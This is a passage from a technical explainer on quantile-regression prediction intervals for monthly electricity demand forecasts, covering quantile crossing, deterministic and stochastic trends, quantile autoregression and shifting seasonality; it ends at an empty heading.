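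With $n$ months of data, a forecast $h$ months ahead is $(n-1)/2 + h$ months from the average date in the data. The utility's forecasts are 36.5 to 59.5 months from that date, while no observed month is more than 35.5 months from it. Adding data does not bring the forecasts closer to the average date, because each new month moves the average date forward by only half a month and the forecasts by a full month.

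EViews' *Background* notes that the fitted quantiles are also most precise at the average of the predictors. With a straight trend and normal noise with a standard deviation of 12.5 GWh, the standard error of the 5% line is about 3.1 GWh in the middle of the data, 6.2 GWh at month 72 and 9.4 GWh at month 96.

### Crossing in Arctic temperatures

Sottile and Frumento (2021), in *Parametric estimation of non-crossing quantile functions*, ran into this problem when they tried to extend Arctic temperature trends. They modelled daily minimum and maximum temperatures at weather stations with at least 80 years of data. For the long-term trend they used a spline, a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces that join at dates called knots, with one knot every 20 years. They added a second spline that repeated every year, and included products of the two so that the trend in January could differ from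 the trend in July.

Quantile regressions fitted separately can cross, putting a lower quantile above a higher one. Sottile and Frumento found crossing particularly severe when they extrapolated, but they give rates only for observed days. At Kandalaksha in Russia, with data from 1912 to 2018, some quantiles crossed on 45% of days for minimum temperature and 35% for maximum temperature. A single 90% interval is at less risk than these rates suggest. Crossing usually involves neighbouring levels, such as a 98th percentile above the 99th, and on average it affected less than 3% of the range of quantile levels. The 5% and 95% curves are much further apart.

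To reduce crossing, they first made each coefficient a smooth function of the quantile level, using a fifth-degree polynomial in τ. Each of the model's 24 coefficients then has six parameters, or 144 in all. They estimated these together by minimising the pinball loss integrated over every level, which is half the total CRPS. The share of days with crossing fell to 2.9% for minimum temperature and 0.3% for maximum temperature. They then added a penalty for quantiles in the wrong order, which removed all crossing on the observed days.

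They also tested the methods on simulated datasets of two sizes, 1,000 of each, with five regressors. The table shows the average share of observations for which some quantiles were in the wrong order.

| Observations | Levels checked | Separate regressions | Smooth coefficients | Smooth coefficients with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 19 | 38% | 2% | 0% |
| 300 | 99 | 99% | 11% | 0% |
| 600 | 19 | 13% | 0.4% | 0% |
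| 600 | 99 | 96% | 3% | 0% |

Checking more levels finds more crossing because neighbouring quantiles are closer together and smaller errors can swap them. With separate regressions, Sottile and Frumento found crossing in every simulated dataset, even when they checked only 19 levels.

The penalised method was also more accurate at the 95% level. Its mean squared error, calculated from the bias and variance that Sottile and Frumento report for one set of regressor values, was about a quarter lower than that of separate regressions at both sample sizes. At the 97.5% level with 600 observations, it had no advantage because its greater bias offset its lower variance.

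However, the penalty applies only to the observed days, and the curves continue in roughly straight lines after the data end. For maximum temperature on 31 January, the fitted median rises from −7.0 degrees in 1995 to −5.9 in 2015 and −4.7 in 2035. Over the same years, the 99th percentile falls from 3.3 degrees to 2.7 and then 2.0. If both trends continued, the median would overtake the 99th percentile in about 2106. The warmest January days are unlikely to be getting colder while typical ones warm, and the fall is well within the margin of error, as the standard error of the 99th percentile is 1.1 degrees in 2015 and 2.4 degrees in 2035.

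### Sorting the limits

Sorting the fitted quantiles at each date, as Haben and Giasemidis did, puts crossed limits back in order. *Quantile and Probability Curves Without Crossing* (Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Galichon, 2007) proved that, across all levels together, the sorted quantiles are at least as close to the true quantiles as the unsorted ones are. The result holds at each date separately and for any estimation method, so it also applies to future dates.

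If the fitted lower limit $l$ is above the fitted upper limit $u$, swapping them reduces the sum of their pinball losses by $(1-\alpha)(l-u)$ whatever the outcome, so there is no reason to leave them crossed in a forecast. For the district at month 110, the swap lowers the interval score by 20 × 0.9 × 4 = 72.

But sorting doesn't make the interval wide enough. At month 96 the limits are still in order, so sorting has no effect. The sorted interval shrinks to a single point at month 100, then widens by 0.4 GWh a month for reasons unrelated to demand. At month 110 it runs from 208 to 212 GWh and covers only 44% of outcomes if their spread stopped narrowing at month 72.

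Kono (2025), in *Non-Crossing Quantile Regression with Shape Constraints*, objects that sorting destroys the model's linear form and makes its coefficients hard to interpret. This matters more to an economist studying the coefficients than to a utility that only wants the limits. The utility should care more about why the lines crossed. Chernozhukov and colleagues regard crossing that would remain with unlimited data as an obvious sign that the model is wrong, and they recommend a more flexible formula.

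### Constraining the lines

A joint fit that keeps the quantiles in order is still a linear program, because the constraints are linear. Liu and Wu (2011), in *Simultaneous multiple non-crossing quantile regression estimation using kernel constraints*, point out that requiring order at the data points, as Takeuchi and colleagues did, may not prevent crossing elsewhere. More recent joint fits have the same limitation. For example, *A Roof Over Risk* (2026), a study of the risk of falling house prices in Hungary, uses constraints that ensure the right order within the data.

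With a time-only model, the forecaster knows the future values of every regressor and can therefore impose the order on the forecast dates as well. This would not change the district's lines, which are already in order up to month 96. The constraint prevents negative widths but still allows a width of 1.6 GWh.

Constraining the slopes can rule out crossing at every later date. Liu and Wu show that if all the regressors are non-negative, the lines will not cross as long as the intercept and every other coefficient are at least as large at the higher level as at the lower one. The month number is never negative, so this works for the district. The constraint would force the two lines to have the same slope, because without it the 95% line rises more slowly than the 5% line.

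Sines and cosines can be negative, so the utility's main model needs slightly different constraints. It is enough to require that the fitted 95% quantile is no lower than the 5% quantile in each of the last 12 observed months, and that the 95% trend has a slope at least as large as the 5% trend. The interval in any future month is then at least as wide as in the same calendar month of the last year of data. These 13 constraints guarantee the correct order at every future date, but they also prevent the interval from narrowing from one year to the next, even if demand is becoming more predictable.

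Szendrei, Bhattacharjee and Schaffer (2024), in *Fused LASSO as Non-crossing Quantile Regression*, introduce a number that loosens or tightens the non-crossing constraints. At 0 the constraints apply only at the average of the regressors, where the quantiles are already in the right order, so the fit is ordinary quantile regression. At 1 they apply over the observed range of each regressor. With a single trend, a number above 1 extends each end of that range in proportion to its distance from the average date, and 1.68 is enough to reach month 96. As the number grows, the slopes move closer together until the lines are parallel.

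Tighter constraints also introduce bias, because the share of observations below each line can move away from τ. Szendrei and colleagues choose the number by cross-validation. The best value was close to 1 for seven of the nine English regions in their data on food and energy spending. This is some evidence against routinely tightening the constraints, but their data do not involve extending a trend into the future.

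### One slope for every level

The forecaster can also give all the quantiles the same trend by minimising their total pinball loss with separate intercepts and a shared slope. Cai and Jiang (2015), in *Estimation of Non-Crossing Quantile Regression Curves*, list parallel quantile planes, which Koenker proposed in 1984, among the early remedies for crossing. In a model with only a trend, the fitted lines are parallel, so they cannot cross or diverge. The shared slope is also more precise. With normal noise of 12.5 GWh, its large-sample standard error is about 0.11 GWh a month, compared with 0.15 for the slope of the 5% or 95% line fitted alone.

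According to Hansen's econometrics textbook, there is little reason to use quantile regression if all the coefficients except the intercept are the same at every quantile level. But the utility can give both limits the same trend and let only the intercept and the coefficient on the winter dummy differ between them. The interval is then still wider in winter than in summer, but its width is the same every January. This is right for the demand series, whose true trend is 1 GWh a month at every quantile level. It would be wrong for a series whose spread grows as its values rise, although taking logarithms may solve that problem.

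Smooth coefficient functions like those in the Arctic study don't guarantee that quantiles won't cross beyond the data unless the functions have a suitable form. Sottile and Frumento note that quantiles cannot cross if every regressor is non-negative and every coefficient increases with τ. This is essentially Liu and Wu's condition applied to all quantile levels at once, and it shares the drawback that the spread can never shrink as a regressor grows.

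A normal distribution whose log-variance follows a trend avoids crossing and still allows the spread to shrink. If the district's width followed such a trend and matched the fitted widths at months 1 and 72, it would be 7.3 GWh at month 96 instead of 1.6. The width would still fall by a constant percentage each month, so if the actual spread has stopped changing, the interval would still become too narrow, but more slowly. In simulations by Sottile and Frumento, a normal model whose log-variance depended on the regressors had considerable bias because the true distribution was not normal.

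### When growth slows down

Even if the two limits are the right distance apart, both can be too high or too low. Koenker and Xiao recommend treating linear quantile models as local approximations to something more complicated. A straight line may fit six years of demand well enough and still be wrong for the next two. For example, demand growth from new air conditioners slows once most homes have one.

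Suppose a series with no seasonal pattern grows by 1.5 GWh a month for three years and by 0.5 GWh a month afterwards, with normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 12.5 GWh. With unlimited data, both straight quantile lines rise by 1 GWh a month. The interval between them covers about 90% of the observations overall, so coverage in the data looks right. But coverage is 85% at month 72, and it falls to 72% at month 84 and 55% at month 96. Almost all the later misses are below the lower limit.

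The utility might notice the problem by plotting the misses against time, since those below the interval come mostly from the beginning and end of the data. But so few observations fall below the 5% line that the pattern would be hard to distinguish from chance.

Trends can also reverse. The fitted median of minimum temperature at Kandalaksha on 31 January fell from −16.6 degrees in 1955 to −18.5 in 1975. Extending that fall in a straight line would have given −22.3 degrees for 2015, but the fitted value for that year is −13.7.

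### When the level shifts

Suppose monthly demand grows by 1 GWh a month, with normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 12.5 GWh, but a factory closure lowers it by 30 GWh before the last 12 of 72 months. The 95% line changes little, because nearly all of those 12 months would have been below it without the closure. The 5% line flattens more, because only about 5% of all the months can lie below it. With unlimited data, the 5% line rises by about 0.54 GWh a month and the 95% line by 0.87. By month 96, the interval is 69 GWh wide instead of the correct 41, and its upper limit is 21 GWh too high.

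A shift early in the data is more dangerous because it can make the interval too narrow. If demand jumps by 30 GWh after the first 12 months, the 5% line rises faster than the 95% line. The interval is only 29 GWh wide at month 96 and covers about 57% of outcomes, even though the level last shifted seven years earlier. In both cases the spread of demand around its trend was constant, so quantile lines with different slopes can be a sign of a shift in level rather than a change in spread.

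If the forecaster knows when the shift happened, a dummy equal to 1 from that date onwards can account for it. If the dummy has a separate coefficient at each quantile level and there are only 12 months of data after the shift, none of those months can lie below the fitted 5% line, for the same reason as with a holiday dummy. Using the same coefficient at every level avoids this if the shift moved the whole distribution by the same amount.

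No model fitted to past demand can predict a shift that happens after the last observation. If demand drops by 30 GWh during the forecast, an interval that was exactly right before the drop covers less than a quarter of outcomes after it. Recalibration can adjust the interval only after outcomes have started to fall outside it.

### Flexible trends and shorter windows

When quantile lines cross, Hansen's textbook recommends first reconsidering the model. In its example, straight quantile lines for American wages cross at very low levels of education. Taking logarithms of wages solves the problem, and so does letting the lines bend at 11 years of education. Another remedy is to drop the people with very little education, if they are not of interest. A forecaster cannot drop the region where the lines cross, because it is the period being forecast.

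A trend line can bend at a date $c$ if the model includes one more regressor, $\max(0,\, t-c)$, which is zero until $c$ and then grows by 1 each month. Its coefficient is the change in slope. This would remove the bias in the example of slowing growth, where the 5% line is about 19 GWh too high at month 96. But the recent slope would then depend mainly on the last three years of data, which raises the standard error of the limit at month 96 from about 9 to 16 GWh. The limit is even less certain if the utility also has to estimate the date of the bend.

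A quantile smoothing spline does not need the date in advance. It applies a roughness penalty, like the one on the harmonics, to changes in the slope of the trend curve, so the curve bends only where the data support it. After the last observation there are no data to fit, so the continuation with the smallest penalty is a straight line with the final slope. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the end of the curve, where the estimate is least reliable.

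Even large datasets have this problem. *Reference Charts for Fetal Cerebellar Vermis Height* fitted spline quantile curves to the size of part of the brain in 10,605 fetuses. The study had to prevent the curves from falling, because scarce data late in pregnancy would otherwise have produced unrealistic extreme curves. A similar constraint would be risky for electricity demand, which can fall.

The utility could also fit straight lines to only the last 36 months. In the example of slowing growth, this window begins where the growth rate changes, so its lines are unbiased. But by the large-sample formula, the standard error of the 5% limit at month 96 is about 18 GWh. Using all 72 months gives a combined error from bias and chance of about 21 GWh, so the short window is only slightly better even with ideal timing. If growth had not slowed, discarding half the data would have doubled the error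 from 9 to 18 GWh.

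## Why does the interval not widen as the forecast looks further ahead?

A time-only model has no regressor for the horizon. The utility's interval for month 85, a January, comes from that month's row of regressors, which is the same whether the last observation is from month 72 or month 84. An extra year of data would change the fitted coefficients a little, but nothing in the model makes the interval narrower as January gets closer. Once the model is fitted, the width can vary only with the date, through the harmonics, the winter dummy and the difference between the two slopes.

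An interval that does not widen is correct if every departure from the lines is temporary. In the demand series the noise is independent from month to month, so an unusually high February does not help predict March, and month 96 is no harder to predict than month 84. The interval should widen if part of each month's surprise stays in the series, as it would if a large customer moved away, because more of these lasting changes accumulate before a distant month than before a near one.

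### Deterministic and stochastic trends

Suppose the trend is deterministic, $y_t = a + bt + u_t$, where the noise $u_t$ is normal and independent with standard deviation σ. If $a$ and $b$ are known, the forecast for month $T+h$ is $a + b(T+h)$. The forecast error is that month's noise, $u_{T+h}$, so the 90% interval is the forecast plus or minus 1.645σ, which has the same width at every horizon.

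The simplest stochastic trend is a random walk with drift, $y_t = y_{t-1} + b + \varepsilon_t$, where each month starts from the last one's level. After $h$ months the series has reached

$$y_{T+h} = y_T + bh + \varepsilon_{T+1} + \dots + \varepsilon_{T+h}.$$

The best forecast is $y_T + bh$, and its error is the sum of $h$ shocks. The variances of independent shocks add, so the error has variance $h\sigma^2$ and the 90% interval extends $1.645\,\sigma\sqrt{h}$ on either side of the forecast.

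| Horizon (months) | Deterministic trend | Random walk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±1.6σ | ±1.6σ |
| 4 | ±1.6σ | ±3.3σ |
| 12 | ±1.6σ | ±5.7σ |
| 24 | ±1.6σ | ±8.1σ |

In the middle column σ is the standard deviation of the noise around the line, and in the last column it is the standard deviation of one month's shock.

The lecture notes *The Stark Difference Between the Prediction Intervals of Deterministic Trend Models* derive the same result. According to the notes, most economists think the constant-width interval is too optimistic, especially at long horizons, because in their experience outcomes fall outside it too often. The notes plot two simulated series with the same slope. The one with a deterministic trend crosses its trend line constantly, while the random walk stays on one side for long stretches.

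Many series are between these two extremes, with departures that fade over several months. If a share φ of each departure carries over to the next month, the error variance at horizon $h$ is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{1-\varphi^{2h}}{1-\varphi^2},$$

which grows at first and then levels off. Hitchcock, in *Prediction Limits*, fits this model to 35 colour measurements and estimates φ at 0.57. The 95% interval is 19.5 units wide one step ahead, 22.5 at two steps and 23.8 at ten.

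When departures from the line fade, a time-only interval is too wide at short horizons but about right at long ones. Suppose demand departs from its line with a standard deviation of 12.5 GWh and φ is 0.8. A forecaster who uses the latest value needs limits of ±12.3 GWh one month ahead, ±18.8 at four months and ±20.5 at twelve, whereas the time-only limits are ±20.6 throughout. Even one month ahead, the time-only limits cover 90% of outcomes on average. But if demand was 20 GWh above the line last month, they have only a 73% chance of containing this month's demand, and nearly all the misses are above the upper limit.

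### Visitors to Australia

The textbook section *Stochastic and deterministic trends* fits both kinds of trend to annual international visitor numbers for Australia from 1980 to 2010. Both models estimate growth of 0.17 million visitors a year, and their one-step errors are of similar size. The coefficients imply that the 90% interval one year ahead is about ±0.3 million in either model. Ten years ahead, it is ±0.5 million with the deterministic trend and ±1.2 million with the stochastic one. The deterministic model's interval widens a little because its errors carry over from year to year. A quantile regression on time alone would not allow for this carry-over.

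According to the textbook, stochastic trends are safer, particularly at long horizons, because a deterministic trend assumes that the slope will never change. *Dynamic regression models*, a set of course slides with the same example, also advises against extending deterministic trends too far. Neither source compares the intervals with later visitor numbers, so the example shows how much the choice of model matters, but not which model was right.

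### Fitting a line to a random walk

A straight line can seem to fit a random walk well. Nelson and Kang (1983), in *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, found that regressing a random walk with no drift on time gives an $R^2$ of about 0.44, however long the series is. The usual tests are strongly biased towards finding a trend that isn't there.

Suppose demand in a town is a random walk that drifts upwards by 1 GWh a month, with shocks of 5 GWh and no seasonal pattern. Over 72 months, a least-squares line would typically account for more than 80% of the variance. The residuals would have a standard deviation of about 11 GWh and a correlation of nearly 0.9 between neighbouring months. They would stay above or below the line for long stretches, a pattern that is easy to mistake for a business cycle. In Nelson and Kang (1981), *Spurious Periodicity in Inappropriately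 Detrended Time Series*, the strongest false cycle has a period of 0.83 times the length of the sample, or five years for the town.

The forecast continues along the line regardless of the latest level. At month 72 the line typically misses the actual level by about 15 GWh, and for a random walk that gap does not tend to close. The table follows from the variances that Clements and Hendry derived in a paper discussed below. The coverage figures are calculated as if the interval always had its typical width of ±18 GWh, which is based on the residuals.

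| Horizon (months) | Standard error, fitted line (GWh) | Standard error, latest value plus drift (GWh) | Coverage of the line's ±18 GWh interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.4 | 5.0 | 73% |
| 4 | 19.1 | 10.3 | 65% |
| 12 | 25.7 | 18.7 | 52% |
| 24 | 34.6 | 28.3 | 40% |

Quantile regression has the same problem. Coverage still looks right in the data used for fitting, but the misses come in runs.

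The slope is also much less certain than the software reports. Clements and Hendry (2000), in *Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models*, simulated random walks of 100 periods. The usual formula, which treats the 100 residuals as independent, gave the slope of the fitted line an average standard error of 0.043 percentage points, but the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.515. Phillips and Durlauf (1988), in *Trends versus Random Walks in Time Series Analysis*, had already worked out the large-sample theory of such regressions, which most researchers had studied only by simulation.

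### Choosing between the two trends

Textbooks usually apply the deterministic model to a series with a deterministic trend and the stochastic model to a random walk, then compare the results. Clements and Hendry objected that a forecaster has only one series, for which at most one of the models is right. They therefore calculated the errors of both models on both kinds of series.

If a series has a deterministic trend with known coefficients, forecasting from the latest value doubles the error variance at every horizon, because the forecast includes that value's noise. On a random walk, a fitted line does worse relative to the correct model at short horizons than at long ones. With 72 observations, its error variance is almost 11 times the correct model's one month ahead but only 1.5 times at 24 months, because by then the accumulated shocks add more to the error than the starting point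 does.

The actual errors grow at a rate that depends mainly on the series, but the model determines how much the reported interval widens. At 24 months, the town's line has errors only about a fifth larger than the correct model's, yet its interval covers 40% of outcomes instead of 90%.

The opposite mistake makes the interval far too wide. If a series has a deterministic trend and independent noise with a standard deviation of 12.5 GWh, its month-to-month changes have a standard deviation of 17.7 GWh. A forecaster who treats the series as a random walk multiplies that figure by $\sqrt{h}$. With an allowance for the estimated drift, the 90% interval at 24 months is ±164 GWh, while ±21 GWh would be correct if the coefficients were known. A careful forecaster would notice that increases tend to follow decreases in such a series, which does not happen in a random walk.

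The utility could rule out either extreme with 72 months of data, because the correlation between neighbouring residuals would be near zero in one case and near 0.9 in the other. It is much harder to distinguish a random walk from departures that fade slowly. With φ at 0.9, 0.95 and 1, the one-month interval is ±1.6σ in each case, but the 24-month interval is ±3.8σ, ±5.0σ and ±8.1σ. Clements and Hendry point out that such cases are difficult to separate with statistical tests. In their simulations with a deterministic trend and φ = 0.9, the random walk with drift forecast better than the true type of model with fewer than 50 observations, because it required estimating one coefficient instead of three.

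They also tried both models on British national income from 1870 to 1993, forecasting the last 25, 50, 75 and 100 years. The intervals around the deterministic trend were generally too narrow, and those around the stochastic trend were too wide. The deterministic trend gave better forecasts over 75 and 100 years but worse ones over 25 and 50. When they repeated this from many starting dates, the simple line was the least accurate model up to 50 years ahead, but allowing its errors to carry over from one period to the next made it competitive. The results for longer horizons rest on few forecasts.

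More recent evidence suggests that a random walk can also make intervals widen too quickly. *Distributional Forecasting of EU Asylum Applications with Dynamic Multivariate Count Models* (2026) reports coverage for monthly forecasts in 27 countries, using the model with the lowest CRPS for each country and horizon. The range from the 10% to the 90% quantile should contain 80% of outcomes. It contained 80% one month ahead, but 86% at three months and 90% at six. The paper suggests that the variances in its random-walk models may build up too fast. Because coverage was already too high at six months, it would be risky for the utility to apply the $\sqrt{h}$ rule over two years without checking it.

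### Uncertainty about the coefficients

Even if the trend really is deterministic, the interval should widen somewhat because the coefficients are estimates. For a least-squares line with independent errors, Clements and Hendry give the approximate variance of the forecast error as

$$\sigma^2\left(1+\frac{4}{T}+\frac{12h}{T^2}+\frac{12h^2}{T^3}\right).$$

With 72 observations, the correct interval is about 3% wider than the usual one when forecasting one month ahead and 6% wider at 24 months. Hitchcock gives a similar correction for a pair of harmonics and considers both corrections small enough to ignore in large samples.

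The effect is larger for quantile lines because they are less precise. With noise of 12.5 GWh, the standard error of a fitted limit at month 96 was about 9.4 GWh. Demand exceeds the upper limit 19% of the time if the limit is 9.4 GWh too low, and about 1% of the time if it is 9.4 GWh too high. These average 10%, twice the intended 5%, so errors in the limit don't cancel out. By the large-sample formula, an interval between two such limits covers about 86% of outcomes one month ahead and 81% at 24 months, even though the model has exactly the right form. To restore 90% coverage at month 96, each limit would have to be about 5 GWh further out.

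The drift of a random walk is also an estimate, and the effect of any error in it grows with each month forecast. Accounting for this error multiplies the interval's width by $\sqrt{1+h/T}$, which raises the 24-month half-width from 8.1σ to 9.3σ.

A forecaster can include this uncertainty by bootstrapping the model and adding noise to each forecast. If the residuals are dependent, the forecaster has to resample blocks of consecutive months, and six years of data contain few blocks long enough to preserve slow swings in the residuals.

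### Past values and quantile autoregression

The most direct remedy is to make past values regressors, which improved the day-ahead forecasts for Rhode Island considerably. In a quantile autoregression, the conditional quantile depends on the previous value:

$$Q_\tau(y_t\mid y_{t-1}) = \theta_0(\tau) + \theta_1(\tau)\,y_{t-1}.$$

The forecaster fits the model by minimising the pinball loss as before, and can add trend and seasonal terms. *Neural Multi-Quantile Forecasting for Optimal Inventory Management* (2021) describes a version that uses several past values and regressors such as the day of the week.

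If $\theta_1$ is the same at every level, the previous value only moves the distribution up or down. Koenker and Xiao let it vary, so that large upward shocks can last longer than downward ones. In one of their simulated series, the coefficient is 0.85 + 0.25τ, which exceeds 1 for shocks above the 60% level. A run of such shocks drives the series away from its average at an increasing rate, but the series still returns in the long run because the average squared coefficient is 0.96, below 1.

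Interest rates on three-month US Treasury bills from 1971 to 2015 behave similarly. Koenker found a least-squares coefficient of 0.99, which suggests a random walk. But the quantile coefficients were below 1 in the lower half of the distribution and above 1 in the upper half, an asymmetry that an ordinary random-walk model would miss. These coefficients put the series at the edge of the conditions for a long-run average to exist.

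If the coefficients on $y_{t-1}$ differ between quantiles, the lines cross at some value of $y_{t-1}$, as trend lines with unequal slopes do at some date. Koenker and Xiao consider crossing a more serious problem here than in ordinary regression, because the model generates the values that later serve as regressors. In their interest-rate example, the lines crossed when rates were below 4%, and a squared term for low rates eased the problem. If demand keeps growing, the previous value will leave the range of the data, as the date does in a time-only model.

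Standard errors also become less reliable. In *Unit Root Quantile Autoregression Inference*, Koenker and Xiao show that when the series may be a random walk, the usual test statistic is not normally distributed, even in large samples. They derive the correct distribution, and in simulations with non-normal shocks, their tests detected departures from a random walk better than least-squares tests did.

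A quantile autoregression also forecasts only one period ahead, because the forecast for month 74 needs the value for month 73. For a random walk, the correct 95% limit after 24 months is 8.1σ above the forecast. Putting the 95% limit for month 73 into the 95% equation for month 74, and continuing in the same way, adds 1.645σ at each step. After 24 months the limit is 39.5σ above the forecast, which is too far because the calculation assumes that every monthly shock is at its 95th percentile.

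### A separate regression for each horizon

The forecaster can avoid intermediate months by fitting a different equation for each horizon:

$$Q_\tau(y_{t+h}\mid y_t) = a_h(\tau) + b_h(\tau)\,y_t + \text{trend and seasonal terms for month } t+h .$$

With a separate regression for each limit at each horizon, the interval widens with $h$ only as far as the data support, and the forecaster does not have to assume either a random walk or fading departures. The utility would need 48 regressions to get two limits at 24 horizons. The limits can jump from one horizon to the next because each regression has its own sampling error.

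The main drawback is the shortage of long forecasts to learn from. A 72-month record has only 48 pairs of months that are 24 months apart, and about 2.4 of them would lie below the 5% quantile line. Neighbouring pairs also share almost all the same shocks, and the record contains just three non-overlapping two-year periods.

*Fixed-smoothing Uniform Inference for Quantile Regression* (2026) predicts US stock returns from stock market variance 1, 3, 12 and 24 months earlier, with a separate regression at each horizon. The effect of variance is strongest at short horizons, particularly in the tails of the return distribution. At longer horizons it is smaller and estimated less precisely.

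Karmakar, Chudý and Wu (2021), in *Long-term prediction intervals with many covariates*, ran into the same limit when forecasting totals over a long period. Their basic method sums past residuals over windows as long as the forecast period and uses the quantiles of those sums. It allows for strongly dependent errors, but in simulations it failed when the forecast period was long relative to the data. Resampling blocks of residuals improved coverage, and they used this version to forecast electricity prices over 17 weeks. They have not yet proved that the resampling step is valid.

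The usual alternative is to fit a one-step model and apply it repeatedly. *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence that this is typically more accurate than separate regressions unless the model is badly misspecified. It uses separate regressions only for models with extra regressors whose future values it cannot predict. Scarce data is a strong reason to prefer a one-step model for the utility's longer horizons, although errors in the model's form compound with each step.

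### Differencing

If shocks are permanent, the forecaster can model the changes $y_t - y_{t-1}$ and add the forecast changes to the latest value. An average change then replaces the trend line. This differencing also helps after a level shift, because the next forecast starts from the new level.

A forecaster can't add the quantiles of monthly changes to get a two-year interval. They have to assume the $\sqrt{h}$ rule, fit the quantiles of changes over each horizon, or simulate. For a series with a deterministic trend, differencing also adds the last observed month's noise to every forecast.

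With seasonal data, one could instead take changes from the same month a year earlier, which removes a fixed seasonal pattern. The utility would lose 12 of its 72 observations. In the demand series, the correct January half-width would rise from 32.9 to 46.5 GWh, because the change contains the noise of two Januaries. Under the formula for this kind of forecast in the textbook section *Prediction intervals*, the interval has the same width for the first 12 months and is $\sqrt{2}$ times as wide for the next 12.

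Hitchcock finds differencing simpler than fitting a trend and modelling the residuals, and says it usually works better unless the trend is too clear for differencing to handle. But Clements and Hendry cite simulations by Diebold and Kilian in which testing for a random walk before deciding whether to difference gave better forecasts than always differencing. Those simulations had no sudden shifts in level.

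### Simulating paths from one-step quantiles

Simulation turns one-step quantiles into an interval at any horizon. The forecaster draws a random number $U$ between 0 and 1 and sets next month's demand to its quantile at level $U$, given the latest value. The forecaster then puts this demand into the equation for the following month, draws a new random number, and continues for 24 months. After several thousand such runs, the 5% and 95% quantiles of the simulated values at each horizon $h$ form the interval. High and low shocks now partly cancel, so for a random walk the width grows with $\sqrt{h}$.

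The method needs the whole distribution at each step. If the utility has fitted levels from 5% to 95%, a 24-month path has a 92% chance of including at least one quantile outside that range, so the forecaster must assume something about the tails. The forecaster must also sort any crossing quantiles first. *Joint Quantile Shrinkage* (2025) simulates paths similarly, shuffling the quantile levels at each step, for models of several economic series at once. Accuracy fell as the horizon grew, but it fell less when the quantiles were estimated together than separately.

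Some methods can use fewer quantile equations. *Using quantile time series and historical simulation to forecast financial risk* (2025) models a single low quantile of investment returns. It divides each past return by the size of the quantile forecast for that day, then draws from these ratios and rescales them to build future paths. This assumes that the ratios are independent and have the same distribution every day. A version for demand would need a similar assumption about departures from the trend.

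An even simpler method is to resample the errors of an ordinary forecast. For the Dow Jones share index, *Prediction intervals* starts from the latest value and adds randomly chosen past errors. The 95% interval widens from 90 points at one day ahead to 274 points at ten days, almost the same as the formula based on the normal distribution gives. The utility's errors are much larger in winter than in summer, so it would have to resample them by season.

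Simulated paths can also become explosive. *Forecasting Oil Prices Across the Distribution* (2026) found this risk in a model of several series, especially at extreme quantile levels, and used normal shocks for its forecasts instead. Its justification is that the sum of many shocks becomes approximately normal at long horizons. That justification is weaker for the first few months, when few shocks have accumulated, and does not hold if the shocks depend strongly on one another.

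## What do fixed harmonics and calendar dummies miss about seasonality?

In a time-only model, harmonics and month dummies add the same amount to demand every January, so the seasonal part is as rigid as the trend line. OTexts' *Dynamic harmonic regression* describes this as a minor drawback, because seasonality is usually very stable except over long periods. Electricity demand can be an exception. Zimmermann and Ziel (2024), in *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models*, note that hot weather raises demand through cooling, and cold weather raises it where people heat with electricity. The seasonal pattern therefore changes if households change their cooling or heating equipment.

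### A pattern that changes over the years

Suppose new air conditioners and better insulation gradually move the peak from winter to summer, so that the seasonal effect in month $t$ is

$$(40-0.5t)\cos\frac{2\pi(t-1)}{12}.$$

The January effect falls from almost 40 GWh in the first year to under 10 in the sixth. After month 80 it is negative, and July becomes the peak. This change is fast, but it makes the problem easy to see. The noise in this example has a standard deviation of 12.5 GWh all year.

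A single sine and cosine fitted to the 72 months gives roughly the average pattern, a swing of 22 GWh either way. An interval of ±24 GWh around it covers about 90% of the months in the past six years. The table shows how the same interval performs in the seventh year, ignoring estimation error.

| Month | Fitted seasonal effect (GWh) | True effect (GWh) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | +22 | +3.5 | 67% |
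| April | 0 | 0 | 94% |
| July | −22 | −0.5 | 57% |
| October | 0 | 0 | 94% |

Coverage for the whole year is 76%. In January nearly all the misses fall below the interval, and in July nearly all fall above it, so the utility would hold too much capacity in winter and too little in summer.

The simplest remedy is to fit the model only to a rolling window of recent data. Using the last 36 months raises coverage to 82% in January and 76% in July, again ignoring estimation error. However, fewer than two of those 36 observations would lie below the 5% curve.

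Weights are a gentler version of the same idea. The forecaster minimises

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lambda^{T-t}\rho_\tau(y_t-\hat q_t),$$

where $T$ is the last observed month and λ is slightly below 1. With λ = 0.97, a month from three years ago counts a third as much as the latest one. The average age of the data falls from 36 months to 23, and the 72 observations are worth about 52 equally weighted ones. The problem is still a linear program.

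A window shorter than a year can worsen coverage, because it consists mostly of data from the previous season. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Weather Forecasting* (2026) reports this effect for 90% intervals whose width was adjusted using past errors. For forecasts ten days ahead, coverage in the worst season was 2.1 percentage points from the target when the adjustment used errors from the whole year, and 4.7 points when it used only the last 90 days.

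The forecaster can also multiply the harmonics by time, adding $t\cos(2\pi t/12)$ and $t\sin(2\pi t/12)$ to the regressors. The size and timing of the peak can then change steadily, and the model has the right form for the example. But the two extra coefficients make the estimated limits less precise far from the middle of the data. By the large-sample formula, they raise the standard error of the 5% limit at month 96 from about 10 to 16 GWh. The model also extends the change indefinitely, as a trend line does. If the shift to summer had stopped at month 72, the forecast for July of the eighth year would be 9.5 GWh too high.

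Another approach is to let the harmonic coefficients drift at random and update them with every new observation. Recent data then count more without a sharp cut-off, and the forecast's uncertainty can include future changes in the seasonal pattern. Young, Pedregal and Tych describe a method of this kind for series whose behaviour changes over time. They call it dynamic harmonic regression, but OTexts uses that name for fixed harmonics with correlated errors.

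Hatalis and Kishore (2017), in *A Composite Quantile Fourier Neural Network for Multi-Horizon Probabilistic Forecasting*, keep time as the only input but estimate the cycle lengths from the data. All quantiles share cycle lengths and peak dates, but each has its own wave heights. Estimating a cycle's length is useful when it is unknown, but the length of a yearly pattern is already known, and estimating it risks error. If the utility's estimate were 12.1 months, the fitted peak would be almost a month late after eight years.

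### Swings that grow with the level

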